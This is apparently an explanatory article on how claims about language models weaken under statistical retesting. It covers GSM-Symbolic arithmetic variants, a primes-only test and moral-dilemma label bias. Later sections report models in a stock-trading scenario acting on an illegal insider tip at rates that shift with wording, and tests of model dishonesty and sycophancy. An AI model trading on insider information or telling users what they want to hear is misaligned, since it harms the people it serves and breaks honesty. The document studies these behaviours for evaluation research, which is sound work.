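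Weinberger and Hozez found that the instruction seemed to raise the success rate on difficult tasks by 4.8 points. They then checked this result themselves by using some runs to identify the difficult tasks and other runs to measure the effect. The tasks that had looked difficult in the first runs did not stay difficult in the others, and the benefit fell to 0.4 points. Chance failures can make a task look difficult, and its success rate will then tend to be higher in a second set of runs whatever the prompt.

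## Capability and behaviour claims that weakened on retesting

Several well-known claims about what language models can do and how they behave have also weakened on retesting. Some of the original studies had too few items to support their conclusions. In others, the result depended on the wording or on a one-sided choice of items, so a larger sample would not have helped.

### Old arithmetic problems with new numbers

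GSM8K's arithmetic problems have been public since 2021, so developers may have trained models on them by accident. To check, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. In one original problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys in all, so the tube holds 14 balls. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and a tube of balls, which makes 238 toys in all, so the tube holds 90 balls.

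Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants of each of 100 problems and arranged them into 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem. They tested 25 models, using greedy decoding for all but two OpenAI models that didn't allow it. For 22 of the 25, average accuracy was lower on the variants than on the original problems. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, scored 87% on the originals and 79.1% on the variants. They hypothesized that the models can't reason logically and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

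A few of the published scores look like copying errors. Five models have exactly the same average on the variants as their instruction-tuned versions. As a result, Gemma-7b appears to lose 24 points and Llama3-8b appears to gain 14. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez reran both models in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and Llama3-8b lost 8 points.

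### What 5,000 questions from 100 outlines are worth

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a t-test to compare the 50 set scores with the original score. For Gemma2-9b-it, the set scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their mean has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or 0.42 points. The 7.9-point gap between that mean and the original score is nearly 19 standard errors.

The t-test treats the original score of 87% as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and would probably have been different with other numbers in the same question templates. A fairer test treats the original questions as one more set and compares their score with the spread of scores on the other 50. For Gemma2-9b-it, the original score is 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is still significant. For Phi-3.5-mini, the gap of 5.9 points is 1.7 standard deviations, which is not significant, although the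 t-test gave a p-value below 0.001.

A claim about arithmetic problems in general also has to allow for the choice of outlines. The published figures for Gemma2-9b-it are enough to estimate how much this matters:

- With an accuracy of 79.1%, the total variance of the scores is 0.791 × 0.209, or about 0.165.
- Every set uses the same 100 outlines, so the sets differ only in their names and numbers. The variance within outlines is therefore about 100 × 0.030², or 0.09.
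- The remaining 0.076, or 46% of the total, lies between outlines.

With 50 questions per outline, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.46, or 23.5, so the 5,000 questions provide about as much evidence as 210 independent ones. Adding more questions per outline would raise this to at most about 220.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the differences in accuracy between question sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9b's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, but at this accuracy, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 independent questions.

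Model scores varied more when the problems had more steps. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) reanalysed the published figures in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. The full version, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), points out that scores naturally vary more as accuracy approaches 50%, which explains part of the increase. On the hardest problems, Gemma2-9b-it had an accuracy of 41.8% and a standard deviation of 6.0 points, while 100 independent questions at that accuracy would give a standard deviation of at most 4.9.

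### The retest of 20 models

Ivanova and colleagues had only the published averages, so they used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's two scores. Three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of these four results, for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b, depend on the scores that look like copying errors.

Długosz and colleagues collected new answers from 20 of the models, leaving out the four from OpenAI and one they could not run. They fitted a logistic mixed model to each language model's answers, with a random intercept for each outline. They then resampled the 100 outlines with replacement 2,000 times and refitted the mixed model to each sample. They kept each outline's original problem and 50 variants together when resampling, so the p-values account for the dependence among them.

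Nineteen of the 20 models were less accurate on the variants, and eight of these declines were significant at the 5% level. The table shows those eight. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that, within an outline, the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a variant as for the original.

| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Corrected p-value | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for larger numbers |
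|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
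| Mathstral-7B-v0.1 | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The corrected p-values use the Holm method, which multiplies the smallest of the 20 p-values by 20, the next by 19 and so on. Only phi-2's decline remains significant.

The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by summing the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. Sophie's problem has a total of 5.1 and Valeria's has 7.4. When they added this measure to the mixed model, four of the eight declines were no longer significant: those of Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral, gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it.

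Długosz and colleagues say the larger numbers account for the statistical significance of half the cases, but adjusting for them did not eliminate the declines. On the log-odds scale, the adjustment removed about half of Phi-3.5-mini's decline, 40% of Mistral's, and only about a fifth of gemma-2b's and gemma-7b-it's. The p-values for the two gemma models had been close to 0.05, so a small change was enough to make them nonsignificant.

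Ivanova and colleagues found separate evidence that larger numbers matter by measuring how well two models add numbers of different sizes. They calculated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the ranges in Sophie's outline, and 86.6% of the time with smaller ranges closer to the original problem. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was less than a percentage point.

Phi-2's large decline also seems to come mostly from arithmetic errors. When Długosz and colleagues had it write a short Python program, which a computer then ran, its accuracy was 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. With a more structured version of the same prompt, the scores were 66.0% and 63.8%. A model that had only memorized solutions to the original problems should still have done worse on the variants.

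For the other seven models, the gap between originals and variants also shrank with nearly all of the four new prompts, although overall accuracy sometimes fell. With one new prompt, Meta-Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the originals dropped from 55% to 16%. Five of the eight models had no significant decline with any of the new prompts. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose these eight models for their significant declines with the first prompt, and significant estimates tend to be too large.

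### Too few problems to settle it

The 12 nonsignificant results don't show that those models did equally well on the variants. For example, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points with a p-value of 0.08, and the 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.21 to 1.07, which is consistent with either no decline or a very large one.

For most of the models with declines of 5 points or more, the p-values imply a standard error of roughly 3.5 points. The minimum detectable effect for one model is therefore about 10 points, and only phi-2's decline was larger. Detecting a 5-point decline in a single model with 80% power would take nearly 400 original problems. Adding more variants would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only one original for each outline.

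The declines look more convincing taken together. If the 20 results were independent and equally likely to go either way, at least 19 declines would occur by chance about once in 50,000 experiments. But all the models answered the same 100 original problems, and if those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, most models would do worse on the variants for that reason alone.

The average decline was 5.3 points. Its standard error depends on how strongly the models' errors are correlated. If each model's standard error is 3.5 points, the standard error of the average would be 0.8 points with no correlation, 2.0 with a correlation of 0.3 and 3.5 with perfect correlation. The decline would be significant in the first two cases but not in the third. The most plausible reading is that accuracy falls modestly on average, but the study can't show which models are affected.

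To avoid counting related models twice, Ivanova and colleagues tested two groups of seven models, each with only one model per family, and got p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. Their test accounts for random variation in the choice of models but not in the choice of problems, so it is subject to the fixed-effect fallacy.

A decline in accuracy alone could not establish the conclusion about reasoning. A model could also do worse on the variants because its training data included the original answers or because it makes more mistakes with larger numbers. The GSM-Symbolic comparison therefore combined low power with a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions.

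### Adding an irrelevant detail

Another part of Mirzadeh and colleagues' study had enough statistical power. They added a detail to each problem that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5 to 65.7 points, depending on the model, and Ivanova and colleagues found the decline statistically significant for every model.

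*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original details were not public, so the retest used Claude Opus 4.6 to generate new ones for 945 questions. Across all these questions, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study. But many of the details could reasonably have changed the answer. In one basketball problem, the added detail was that officials had reviewed three of a player's baskets and counted them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers.

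GPT-5.5 then classified the details and marked only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. On those questions, accuracy fell by no more than 2 points, and none of the declines was statistically significant. A sample of 117 could miss a decline of a few points, but not one of 30 points, roughly GPT-4o's decline in the original study.

The filter may have made the test too easy, however. A language model decided which details were irrelevant, so it may have removed the ones that mislead language models most. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed only modestly with the first and kept about 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the declines were not statistically significant with either selection. People would have to classify the details, preferably including the original ones, to determine whether the first study measured poor reasoning or ambiguous questions.

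### A test that contained only primes

In July 2023, news media reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics within three months, based on a study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. According to *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem...* (Confino, 2023), GPT-4's accuracy at recognizing a prime number fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

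The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the test contained only primes, so the correct answer was always "yes". A model that called every number prime would score 100% and one that called no number prime would score 0%, although neither could tell primes from other numbers. A change in the default answer from "yes" to "no" would therefore look like a total loss of ability.

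Both models would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of primes and non-primes. If the numbers were chosen at random, the ranking would be reversed. Only about one in ten numbers around the size of 17,077, Confino's example from the test, is prime, so the model that always answered "no" would score about 90% and the one that always answered "yes" about 10%.

Testing more primes would only have made the misleading percentages more precise. The study had ample power to detect the change in GPT-4's answers. Zou told Confino that the June version had also stopped showing its reasoning, and stressed that users should keep monitoring models for such changes. There is good evidence for that advice, but a test that used only primes can't show whether GPT-4 had become worse at telling primes from non-primes.

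### Moral dilemmas with new labels

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. Takemoto put similar dilemmas to several language models and reported that most of them, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) repeated Takemoto's experiment with 50,000 dilemmas and got almost the same results for Llama 2 7B.

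When researchers changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model chose B in nearly every valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always answers B should show no preference between, for example, young and old people, but it appeared to have preferences because the dilemmas were unbalanced. The option that favored the larger group was Case 1 in 6,256 of 8,342 dilemmas (75%), and the option that favored pets over humans was Case 1 about as often. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore appear to favor larger groups, and pets over humans. In dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians, each group always had the same label, so the results could not separate a preference for a label from a preference for a group.

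With 50,000 dilemmas, the standard errors were small, so the false preferences were highly significant. Only a new design could remove the imbalance in option order, so Oh and Demberg generated new dilemmas in which each option was equally likely to come first. Some smaller models then showed hardly any preferences on many of the questions. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed fairly clear preferences, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

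Oh and Demberg next gave four open models the balanced dilemmas in 16 formulations. For both kinds of label, they swapped the labels, swapped the order of the options, changed the punctuation or altered a few words of the instructions.

| Model | Average share of answers that changed, "Case" labels | Average share that changed, letter labels | Share of dilemmas with the same answer in all 16 formulations |
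|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

The last column overstates how erratic the largest model was. On average, each of the 15 reformulations changed about 21% of the model's answers. If those changes had been independent, only about 3% of the dilemmas would have kept the same answer throughout. In fact 12.6% did, which suggests that the model had stable preferences in some dilemmas. It was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, two of the preferences Takemoto had reported.

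The averages also include some random variation, because Oh and Demberg used Takemoto's temperature of 0.6 and some answers would have changed even if they had resubmitted the same prompt. This variation can't explain the largest effects. When they swapped the order of the options, Mistral 7B changed 78% of its answers, as it would if it usually picked whichever option came first.

The models did much better when only one option involved deaths. Oh and Demberg report high accuracy on these questions across the different prompts, so the models could generally follow the instructions. The original claim weakened because the preferences depended on wording and the dilemmas were unbalanced, not because the sample was small.

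### An insider-trading scenario in 37 versions

Wording can also change the results of safety tests. In 2024, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published a scenario in which a model acts as a stock trader for a struggling company. A colleague passes on a tip about a coming merger, and the model has to decide whether to trade on it, which would be illegal.

Researchers later tested seven newer models on the original scenario and 36 rewritten versions. The rewrites covered nine types of change, such as new names, different punctuation or a complete rewrite with the same dilemma, with four versions of each type. The researchers ran every version 300 times at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never traded on the tip, but the other four often did, at rates that depended heavily on the version.

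Changing the company's name was enough to alter the behavior of Llama 3.3 70B:

| Company name | Share of runs with insider trading |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (the original) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs, each of these figures has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so random variation in the sampled answers can't explain the 45-point gap between the highest and lowest rates. Llama's rate differed by 88.7 points between the two most extreme of all the versions.

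An experimenter who used only the original scenario would have reported a rate of 77%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. That margin would be correct for the exact text but far too narrow for the scenario in general. If the decision had depended on a single token, greedy decoding would have turned the rates of 43% and 53% into 0% and 100%.

The three models that never traded illegally were each run 11,100 times, but on only 37 versions of one scenario. By the rule of three, up to about 8% of similar versions could still lead such a model to trade illegally. The researchers also tested only one kind of temptation, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds.

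The four models that did trade on the tip did so less often, on average, in the rewritten versions than in the original scenario. The original wording may contain something that encourages illegal trading, or the models' training data may have included the published paper. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Rewording three misalignment tests

In a smaller 2026 project, researchers studied whether rewording prompts has similar effects across different safety tests. They tested 14 models for honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and willingness to persuade people of harmful ideas. They used a language model to rewrite each prompt in 26 ways, ranging from adding typing errors to changing the emotional tone.

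The results did not support the predictions that larger models would be more stable and that deeper changes would have larger effects. A change that made one model appear less honest often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on another. Effects in one test also did not carry over to the others.

The design had little power to detect a pattern. The researchers used only two original prompts for each of the first two tests and three for sycophancy. They ran each original 20 times and each rewritten version four times, about 12,000 runs in total. With two prompts and four runs of each rewritten version, a model's score for one kind of change is based on eight answers. If each answer is either honest or dishonest, the standard error of that score can be as high as 18 percentage points, before allowing for the choice of prompts.

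Describing the situation as hypothetical had a more consistent effect. Models were more sycophantic when the prompt did this, though the effect was smaller in more capable models. But this was one of 26 changes in one of three tests, and the relationship with capability depended largely on a few weak Llama models. The result needs a new test with many more prompts.

The researchers also compared the effect of rewording prompts with the variation between repeated runs of the original prompts. In the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score by more than repeated runs did, while the evidence from the other two tests was less clear. Wording therefore probably affects these tests too, but the lack of a common pattern could come from either real differences between models or the small number of prompts.
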